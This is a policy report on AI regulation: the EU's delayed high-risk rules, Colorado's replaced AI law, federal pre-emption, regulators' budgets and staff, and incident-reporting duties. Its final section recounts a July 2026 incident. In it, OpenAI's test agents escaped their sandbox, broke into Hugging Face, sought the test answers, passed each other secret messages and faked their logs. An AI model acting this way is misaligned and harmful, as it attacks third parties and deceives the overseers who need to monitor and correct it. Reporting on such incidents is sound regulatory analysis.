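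The later dates also widen a permanent exemption. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted from the proposal, this test applies to each type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before then can go on selling identical ones.

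A company that launches a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting requirements that would apply to a competitor launching the following month. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. How much other providers benefit from the exemption will depend on what authorities consider a significant change, because companies update most AI software often.

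### What the Omnibus left alone, added and weakened

The Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to fine their providers from 2 August 2026. The Act's prohibitions on practices such as social scoring and, with exceptions, emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore says it is incomplete to describe the package as a postponement.

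The duties to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and to disclose deepfakes also began on schedule in August 2026. Legislators made one concession on providers' duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while anyone launching a new system after 2 August had to comply immediately. The Commission had proposed a six-month transition.

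The same law added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is foreseeable and reproducible. Breaches of the Act's prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's original proposal did not include this ban, so reopening the Act also gave legislators a chance to strengthen it.

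They also strengthened supervision. The AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for many AI systems developed by the same company as the general-purpose model they are built on, and for systems embedded in very large online platforms. For these systems, the European Union's amending regulation sets out powers to inspect premises and to order a company to preserve documents.

Other changes reduced what companies have to do. Since February 2025, they had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Machinery is now covered mainly by its own safety legislation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to that legislation by August 2028.

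The Commission had also wanted to abolish a registration duty for providers that conclude their system is not high-risk even though it falls in a high-risk category. The EU's data-protection authorities warned in a joint opinion that the change would encourage providers to claim exemptions they did not deserve (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Legislators kept the duty in a simpler form.

### Colorado's two delays and repeal

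In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to enact a comprehensive AI law. Its AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Besides its duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the act would have required users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year.

In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite, and moved the act's start date to 30 June 2026. This first delay did not change the act's content. In spring 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. According to ComplianceHub.wiki, a regulatory compliance website, a court order of 27 April temporarily blocked enforcement. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* calls the order an injunction. Companies did not yet owe any duties under the act, so the immediate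 effect was that they no longer faced enforcement at the end of June.

Four days later, on 1 May, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, which passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. Only one senator and six representatives voted against it, according to ComplianceHub.wiki. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped to speed the repeal, but the approaching June deadline and two years of industry criticism might have been enough without it.

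The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. The change is bigger than that delay, because the 2024 duties never applied. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the replacement drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the new law no longer requires a risk-management programme.

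The remaining provisions mostly concern transparency and individual rights. A company that uses automated tools in decisions about jobs, credit or housing must disclose this and provide explanations. People can request corrections and human review of the decision. Companies must keep records for three years, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

The replacement also weakens enforcement with a rule that resembles a grace period. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that until 1 January 2030, a company will have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act. The duty applies from the first day, but a company that waits for a complaint and then complies may never pay a penalty, so it has little reason to check its own systems. The correction may do nothing for someone the system has already rejected for a job.

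The attorney general must also complete the detailed rules, which were optional under the 2024 act, by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. If the attorney general finishes them only at the deadline, companies will have no time to adapt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's pending case might delay the law's start again. The legislature does not reconvene until 11 January, so it would need a special session to change the date before the duties begin.

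### Federal pre-emption and the xAI lawsuits

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. States could still have kept their existing laws and passed new ones. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill late in the year, but failed.

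President Donald Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's act for criticism, and four months later the Justice Department was opposing that act in court.

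State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, called it "absurd" that Washington was declining to regulate AI while telling the states not to regulate it either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Supporters of pre-emption are reasonably concerned about companies facing fifty different sets of rules. But a moratorium removes the state rules whether or not Congress passes a national one, and the 2025 version contained no safety duties to replace the ones it would have suspended.

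So far the order has not suspended the states' frontier AI laws. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order, and New York and Illinois later completed their own laws. The order may still have influenced what legislators were willing to propose, though this is hard to measure. It also leaves companies unsure whether the state duties they are preparing for will last.

Companies can bring constitutional challenges without help from the federal government. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a separate state law that requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data. The law was to take effect three days later. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and asked the court to block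 its enforcement. xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because competitors cannot see them, so forced disclosure destroys its property.

A law still applies while a lawsuit against it continues, unless a judge grants an injunction, so a company that withholds the information in the meantime risks losing the case. If a court accepted that publishing a summary of training data destroys trade secrets, companies could try the same argument against disclosure duties in other AI laws. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

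### Do missing standards justify a delay?

Supporters of the EU's postponement argue that companies cannot know how to comply because the technical standards are missing, so enforcement would be arbitrary.

The standards were late, and the European Union's amending regulation cites their absence and the slow appointment of national authorities as its reasons for moving the dates. These reasons do not apply to Colorado, where the 2024 act did not depend on outside standards and left rulemaking optional. They also do not apply to xAI's trade-secrets claim, because the company objects to the disclosure itself and more time would not resolve that objection.

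Companies may have been able to work out how to comply with some of the requirements. The vaguest ones, such as "appropriate" accuracy, leave providers guessing, and a small company may not be able to afford a wrong guess. Other duties, such as keeping technical documentation and giving instructions to the businesses that use a system, need much less explanation. The data-protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some obligations, such as transparency requirements, but legislators postponed the whole block of high-risk requirements.

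Providers of general-purpose models also had no harmonised standards, but their duties began on time, with a code of practice as a guide. Many smaller businesses apparently wanted similar help for high-risk systems. According to Niestadt, they asked in the Commission's consultation for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

The shortage of outside assessors was a stronger reason for delay. Some high-risk systems must be checked before they go on sale by an independent body that a government has designated under the Act, and designation was also running late. A provider that needed such a check might have been unable to sell its product legally, however well it understood the rules. But the only stand-alone systems that may need an outside check are biometric ones, so the shortage does not explain why tools for hiring or credit decisions also needed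 another sixteen months.

Enforcement could have been arbitrary in that a company in a country with a working regulator could have faced an investigation while a competitor elsewhere had no regulator, and national authorities might have read the same vague requirement differently. But legislators could have dealt with this by suspending fines and leaving the duties in place, as the EU had done for general-purpose models. Regulators could then have studied how companies interpreted the rules before punishing anyone.

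The AI Office's first requests for information suggest that that approach did not get every provider to comply, but it let the Office start asking for explanations within weeks of gaining its powers. When a duty is postponed, a regulator has no compliance to ask about until the duty takes effect.

### What delay costs

Opponents argue that postponement rewards companies that did not prepare. This is hard to dispute, because the savings the Commission estimated go mainly to businesses that had not yet spent the money. Companies that hired staff and tested their systems early paid for work their competitors could put off. That preparation should keep most of its value in the EU, where the main requirements remain. But a company that set up annual impact assessments for Colorado's 2024 act prepared for a duty that no longer exists. Its competitors may reasonably conclude that waiting is safer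 the next time a state passes an AI law.

Delaying these duties leaves people only partly unprotected. An employer that uses a discriminatory hiring tool can still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law, as Consumer Finance Monitor points out about Colorado, and European data-protection law continues to apply. For now, people mostly lose prevention and evidence. Without a duty to test a system for bias and document the results, a rejected applicant may have no way of learning that the software was at fault. Nobody appears to have measured how many people the European delay will affect, and the missing impact assessment would have been an obvious place to estimate the number.

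Critics also warn that one delay leads to another, and Colorado's experience supports them. Its legislators postponed the act without settling their disagreement, faced the same dispute a few months later, along with a federal lawsuit, and then repealed the act. Colorado is only one state, and the EU kept its start date for the general-purpose duties. But requests for more time continued after the Commission proposed a delay. Two telecommunications associations welcomed the proposal and asked for the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were in place.

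The EU chose fixed dates, which made a second postponement harder because it would take another amending law. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a second postponement. But the conditions that led to the first remain. In October 2026 Andres Ojaver, a data-privacy consultant who teaches at Tallinn University of Technology, said that member states were still setting up their authorities and that the standards had been slow to develop, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). The amending regulation's preamble says the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time. If the measures are late again, companies will be able to make the same case for delay in 2027 that succeeded in 2026.

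## Regulators' budgets and staff

The EU said it postponed its high-risk rules partly because many member states had no authority ready to enforce them. Other AI laws could face the same problem, because legislators usually decide on enforcement funding separately from the law itself, often years later and sometimes with a different majority. Regulatory capacity, meaning a regulator's staff, skills, legal powers and equipment, depends heavily on those later decisions.

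### What the money buys

In November 2025 the European Commission estimated the cost of a proposal to put its AI Office in charge of many more AI systems. It expected to spend about €7.7 million in 2027, roughly three-quarters of it on pay for 53 full-time posts. The entry for IT spending was zero in the financial statement, which the Council of the EU published with the proposal.

Some of a regulator's staff need enough technical training to judge a developer's safety tests. Those supervising high-risk systems may also have to examine training data and, when necessary, source code. The regulator also needs lawyers who can turn a technical finding into a case that a judge will uphold.

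Regulators that test models also have to pay for computing. To measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, an evaluator may have to run it on the same task hundreds of times, then repeat the test when the company updates the model. A regulator that cannot afford this has to rely on the company's own results or on outside evaluators. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

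Litigation is the hardest cost for a regulator to predict. A company facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover can justify spending millions on its defence, and an appeal may take years. If a regulator can afford only one such case at a time, other companies can expect a lower risk of enforcement until it ends.

### Appropriations, fees and retained fines

Many regulators depend on appropriations, which a legislature usually approves every year. This keeps a regulator accountable to elected politicians, who can weigh its needs against those of schools or hospitals. It also exposes the regulator to budget disputes unrelated to its work, as when a lapse in Homeland Security's funding forced CISA to cancel its meetings on the cyber-incident rule.

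When a regulator is funded by fees from the companies it supervises, a legislature that is short of money has less reason to cut the regulator's budget. But lawmakers may still control how much the regulator can spend. New York's constitution, for example, requires the legislature to appropriate state money before an agency can spend it, even if the money came from fees.

A regulator can also keep some of the fines it imposes. In 2022 the British government allowed the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, to keep up to £7.5 million a year from fines to cover litigation costs. This helps with expensive cases, but income from fines fluctuates, and a regulator that relied on it for salaries would have a reason to favour cases likely to bring in fines quickly over more important ones. Ireland avoids this incentive by sending data-protection fines to the national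 treasury.

### Suspending a law through the budget

A legislature can leave a law in place but weaken it by cutting the regulator's budget. It can also attach a clause to the budget (an "appropriations rider" in the United States) that forbids an agency to spend money on a particular activity.

OSHA has worked under such a rider since 1976. Congress uses the agency's annual funding act to forbid it to spend money enforcing its rules at farms with ten or fewer employees and no temporary labour camp. The Occupational Safety and Health Act still covers those farms, so their owners owe workers the same general duty as other employers. But federal inspectors cannot investigate a breach, even after a worker has died. States that run their own workplace-safety programmes can inspect small farms if they use their own money.

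Members of Congress vote on the rider as one of hundreds of provisions in a budget, so they don't have to vote separately on whether farmworkers should lose this protection. A legislature could also use a rider to weaken an AI law, for instance by forbidding an agency to spend anything on reviewing safety frameworks. Developers would still have to publish and follow their frameworks, and a later legislature could restore enforcement by dropping the rider.

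### How many people work at the AI Office

The AI Office has about 145 employees, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. About half of them work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a total of 71 people in the unit for regulation and compliance and the unit that supervises the most advanced models. The Office also promotes European AI research and business, and one of its six units is called "Excellence in AI and Robotics", according to the European Commission.

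Reports differ slightly on the size of the unit for advanced models, known as the AI safety unit or A3. Dagens PS cites a researcher's estimate of about 35 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico, gives 37. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Her figure may include experts on loan from national governments, or recruits who had not yet started.

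Outside estimates of how many staff the Office needs are much higher. Dagens PS reports that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, called in *Getting serious about AI rules* for more than 200 people to work on the Act within a year, when only about 30 did. These figures cover different tasks and come largely from people who want stronger enforcement, so they can't establish exactly how many staff the Office needs. But even the lowest is more than twice the two enforcement units' current combined staff.

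In July 2026 AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and Politis expected about 40 new posts in the two units during 2027. These are almost certainly the 38 new posts requested in the Commission's financial statement. The Commission requested them to supervise the AI systems that the Omnibus moved to the Office, such as developers' own chatbots, not frontier models. It planned to fill the other 15 of the 53 posts by moving existing staff, although it acknowledged that those staff were fully occupied.

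The 38 posts therefore don't close the gap in supervising frontier models, and moving the other 15 could widen it. But the two jobs overlap, because someone who evaluates a company's chatbot will learn about the model behind it. The Commission expects each kind of evaluation to strengthen the other.

The Commission pays for all the new posts from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, rather than from fees. It planned to take the 2027 money from the part of the programme that supports AI.

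The Office has also grown more slowly than planned. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), the Commission said in May 2024 that the Office would start work that June with more than 140 staff. The Office reached that number about two years later.

### Pay and recruitment

A larger budget alone would not solve the EU AI Office's recruitment problems. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the Office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. Technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn packages of more than $1 million.

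In its financial statement, the Commission budgeted about €100,000 a year for each contract post. Doubling that for all 48 contract posts would add less than €5 million a year, which is modest for an institution that can fine a single company three times as much. The main obstacle is the EU staff rules, because their pay scales give managers little freedom to raise pay.

Recruits must also be EU citizens, which shrinks the pool of candidates, and Transformer describes political pressure to balance the nationalities of 27 countries. Hiring takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime. The AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

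The UK's AI Security Institute has hired faster than the EU's AI Office. It had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The British government started it with £100 million, more than double the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. The institute can also pay above normal civil-service rates and recruit people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two of the AI Office's employees moved there in 2025. The institute studies models but has no AI law to enforce, so it doesn't need lawyers to bring cases. Still, its hiring shows that a government can attract technical experts if it relaxes its usual employment rules.

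### Staff per supervised company

The AI Office staff's workload also depends on how many companies they supervise. Nobody has published a complete list, but news reports name about ten developers whose models may be advanced enough for the strictest duties. Soares names six large signatories of the Code of Practice, along with Meta and xAI, and tportal adds the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

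A rough count of companies with general-purpose models is 57, which adds two groups together. Transformer reports that 27 companies had signed the Code by mid-September 2025. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office has asked more than 30 companies for missing training summaries. The calculation below assumes that the two groups do not overlap.

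| Staff counted | Number of staff | Companies | Staff per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 36 | about 10 | 3.6 |
| AI safety unit at the size outsiders recommend | 150 | about 10 | 15 |
| Both enforcement units | 71 | about 57 | 1.2 |
| Both units with 40 more posts | 111 | about 57 | 1.9 |

Three or four people could probably read the safety documents that one developer sends in, but they would struggle to run their own tests on every major release too. They also write guidance and answer complaints. The last two rows make the Office look better resourced than it is, because they leave out the AI systems it now has to supervise in addition to models.

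The Office will have to choose which risks to investigate. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all the Office's resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks were in the news. A New York Times investigation found that staffing and budget constraints had already hampered enforcement, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026).

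### Late national authorities

The AI Act leaves most AI systems to national regulators. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks systems already on sale and can impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

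In November 2026 Politico reported that 16 countries had failed to appoint their authorities on time, according to a summary on the Russian news site 72news.ru, *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen one, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions. This count differs from the Commission's list in March, which was missing 19 countries. Some countries may have chosen a regulator without registering it, or the figure of 16 may describe the situation in November rather than at the deadline.

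Delays in appointing authorities already matter because the Act's prohibitions and its duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes are in force, though the high-risk rules don't start until December 2027. In a country without an authority, an employee who discovers that their employer is using a banned emotion-recognition tool has no AI regulator to complain to. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against governments that were late in appointing authorities. These can end in the EU's Court of Justice but usually take years.

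Countries that have designated an authority still have to staff it with people who understand AI. France plans to involve 14 bodies, while Poland and Lithuania have each chosen one, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. Germany has made its telecommunications and energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the central authority but left AI in financial services to the financial regulator, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). When countries use existing regulators, the people checking a credit-scoring tool already know how banks work, but each regulator needs its own AI specialists, who are scarce. The Commission cited member states' difficulty in finding such specialists as one reason for moving more work to the AI Office.

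### California and New York

Before SB 53's duties began, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and several "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). These staff will have other work too, because California has also passed laws on training data, labels for AI-generated media and companion chatbots.

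Neither Bonta's office nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have published how many people work on SB 53. The emergency office mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it should be good at receiving urgent reports at any hour. But judging whether a developer's summary of catastrophic risk is plausible takes different skills. SB 53 provides no money for this work, so both offices have to pay for it from their general budgets or ask the legislature for more.

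New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. Large frontier developers will fund the office in the same way, and the charges should be small for companies of their size. If the office had 20 employees and cost $4 million a year, and eight developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or at most 0.1% of its revenue. The office's size will therefore depend more on politics than on what the companies can afford.

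### Why drug companies accept user fees

American drug companies have paid for part of their own regulation since 1992. Before then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to review a new drug. Companies could not sell the drug during the review, and its patent kept running, so each month of review cost them revenue.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for applications and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency committed to deadlines. Congress also set conditions so that the fees would add to the agency's appropriation instead of replacing it. Typical review times fell by about half in the following decade, and fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

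The arrangement also gave companies influence over the agency's priorities. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already approved. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, time pressure led reviewers to approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

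Frontier AI developers don't need permission to release a model in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, so a slow regulator does not delay their sales. They gain little from paying for a faster one, except perhaps public trust.

The closest parallel is the independent assessment that some high-risk systems need before sale in the EU. Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, providers that apply to the Commission for this assessment would pay a fee. Like drug companies, they would want prompt service. But the fee would pay for assessing new products, so the regulator would still need other money to investigate systems already on the market.

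### The Digital Services Act's supervisory fee

The EU already charges large online platforms and search engines for their supervision, whether or not they want a service from the regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission supervises those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year it estimates the cost of this work and divides it among the companies according to their number of users. A company's fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

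Under the cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the other companies cover its share. Meta objected to this, and both Meta and TikTok challenged the fees the Commission set for 2023.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions in both cases on procedural grounds. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions addressed to each company, but it should have done so in a delegated act, a general legal instrument that Parliament and the Council can block. The court did not reject the principle of charging a fee. It also kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to twelve months, which gave the Commission time to correct the error without having to repay the money at once.

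The case suggests that a supervisory fee can survive a challenge from large companies if legislators specify how to calculate it. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat loss-making companies, which matters more for AI because several leading developers have reported large losses. New York's law avoids this problem because a developer's share doesn't depend on its profit.

The AI Act contains no supervisory fee for general-purpose models. If ten developers equally funded the whole €46.5 million budget that Transformer reports, each would pay €4.65 million. That would be a trivial amount for Google but might be significant for a smaller company such as Mistral, which is an argument for basing any fee on revenue.

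### Ireland's Data Protection Commission

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) shows how long extra money can take to produce results. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that operates across Europe deals mostly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU base. Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and many others have that base in Ireland.

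The DPC had a budget of less than €2 million and about 30 staff in 2014. The Irish government increased the DPC's budget to nearly €12 million by 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, and to about €28 million by 2024, when the DPC had around 250 staff.

The DPC's decisions lagged well behind, and it did not fine a large technology company under the GDPR until December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major European cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The DPC then imposed much larger fines, including €405 million on Instagram in 2022 and €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023. By mid-2025 its GDPR fines totalled more than €4 billion.

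The extra staff probably helped, since a regulator of 30 people could hardly have run so many investigations at once. But other European regulators caused part of the increase. They can object to a draft decision, and a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute. The DPC had proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million in 2021, and raised the fine to €225 million after the board intervened. It had proposed no fine in the case that cost Meta €1.2 billion.

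If the AI Office follows a similar course, people it hires in 2027 may not produce major decisions until around 2030. It will also lack the outside pressure that the DPC faced, because no board of national regulators can overrule the Commission when it supervises general-purpose models.

### Does more money bring more compliance?

The best-known evidence for doubt comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 960 factories. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of the factories. It also had to assign the extra inspections at random, instead of targeting factories where it expected to find violations.

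The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. The researchers attributed this mainly to poor targeting, because the regulator found fewer extreme polluters through random visits than through visits it chose itself. When it chose, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers used a model based on the experiment to estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

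The experiment is weak evidence against larger budgets in general, because it tested one way of spending money, which took away the regulator's discretion. Targeting is also easier for AI regulators in one respect, since they have about ten frontier developers to watch instead of hundreds of factories. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued in an interview with Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the small number of companies with the most capable models. The more relevant lesson for AI is that extra staff who only read companies' reports may achieve little, while staff who can test models have a better chance of finding out what a company has left out.

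Random inspections can work where inspectors can see the problem and order the employer to fix it. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) reports that injuries fell by 9.4% at California workplaces the state had chosen at random for safety inspections, compared with similar workplaces that were not inspected. A missing guard on a machine is easier to spot than a dangerous capability in a model, so AI regulators should not expect as much from a brief visit.

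*Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) compared countries' financial regulators by budget and number of staff, adjusted for the size of the economy and population. Countries with better-resourced regulators tended to have stronger financial markets. This may be partly because a country with a large financial industry has both the means and a reason to pay for a large regulator.

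The supervision of American savings banks provides stronger evidence. In 1983 the office that supervised these banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, and most of its supervisory staff chose not to move. Examinations fell sharply, although the rules stayed the same. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the affected banks took more risks than similar banks elsewhere and later had more costly failures.

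Since the banks did not cause the move, the loss of staff is the most plausible explanation for the difference. The study concerns a sudden loss, so a legislature can't use it to estimate how much a fiftieth or hundredth employee would add. But it suggests that small specialist teams are vulnerable. If AI companies hired five people away from the AI safety unit, the unit would lose about one in seven of its staff, and the Office would need months to replace them.

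## Incident reporting: what must be reported, and who acts on it

Even a well-staffed regulator can't watch every test a developer runs, so AI safety laws require companies to report when something goes wrong. How much the regulator learns depends on how the law defines a reportable incident. Any safety benefit also depends on what the office that receives the report does next.

### The parts of a reporting duty

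A reporting duty has a trigger, a deadline, a recipient, rules on confidentiality and some kind of follow-up.

A law can require companies to report actual harm or dangerous events. Reporting only harm is a fairly clear test, because companies usually know whether someone was hurt. But the regulator won't hear about near misses, in which the same failure occurred but luck or a quick response prevented the damage. Requiring reports of dangerous events gives earlier warning, but companies have to judge how dangerous an event was, and they have an interest in playing it down.

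A short deadline gives the authorities a chance to limit the damage, but it also means the first report will contain guesses. Regulators often ask for a brief notice first and a full account later. SB 53 allows but does not require a developer to amend its report when it learns more.

A 2025 version of SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Developers may be more candid with an office that can't sue them, although it can pass on what they write.

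SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed software flaw. But secrecy also keeps other developers from learning about a failure they might repeat, unless the state's Office of Emergency Services warns them. The office must review each developer's report, but SB 53 doesn't require it to investigate, reply to the developer or warn anyone else.

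### California's four categories

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any of four events:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it kills or injures someone.
2. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which on the most natural reading means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.
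3. "Loss of control" of a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the fourth category covers near misses. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt, and by then the thieves might have been using the model for months.

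Legislators narrowed the definition while considering the bill. A California Legislature analysis lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A California Senate press release promoting the bill gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents companies would have to report, and did not mention injury. The press release described either a wider draft or the bill in loose terms.

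### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's legislature first passed a wider definition of a reportable incident. Even if nobody was hurt, its 2025 bill covered events such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's SB 53, and the final definition largely follows California's. Illinois also modelled its law on SB 53. The three states differ more in deadlines and recipients than in which events must be reported, so a company that does not have to report an event in California probably does not have to report it in the other two.

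The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a chatbot's advice contributes to one user's death, that may be a serious incident under EU rules. Under California's SB 53, it is reportable only if the developer had lost control of the model or someone had tampered with or stolen its weights. The European definition also covers violations of rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, which SB 53 does not cover. But the European definition has no equivalent of California's fourth category, so it does not include a model that deceives its developer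 without harming anyone.

Providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They must report a disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and most other serious harm within fifteen.

### The attack on Hugging Face

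In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the incident. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own work.

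About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53's first and third categories don't apply because nobody is known to have been injured. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but loss of control alone isn't enough. The second category doesn't apply either, because nothing suggests that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion. The agents' conduct otherwise fits two of the law's descriptions of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

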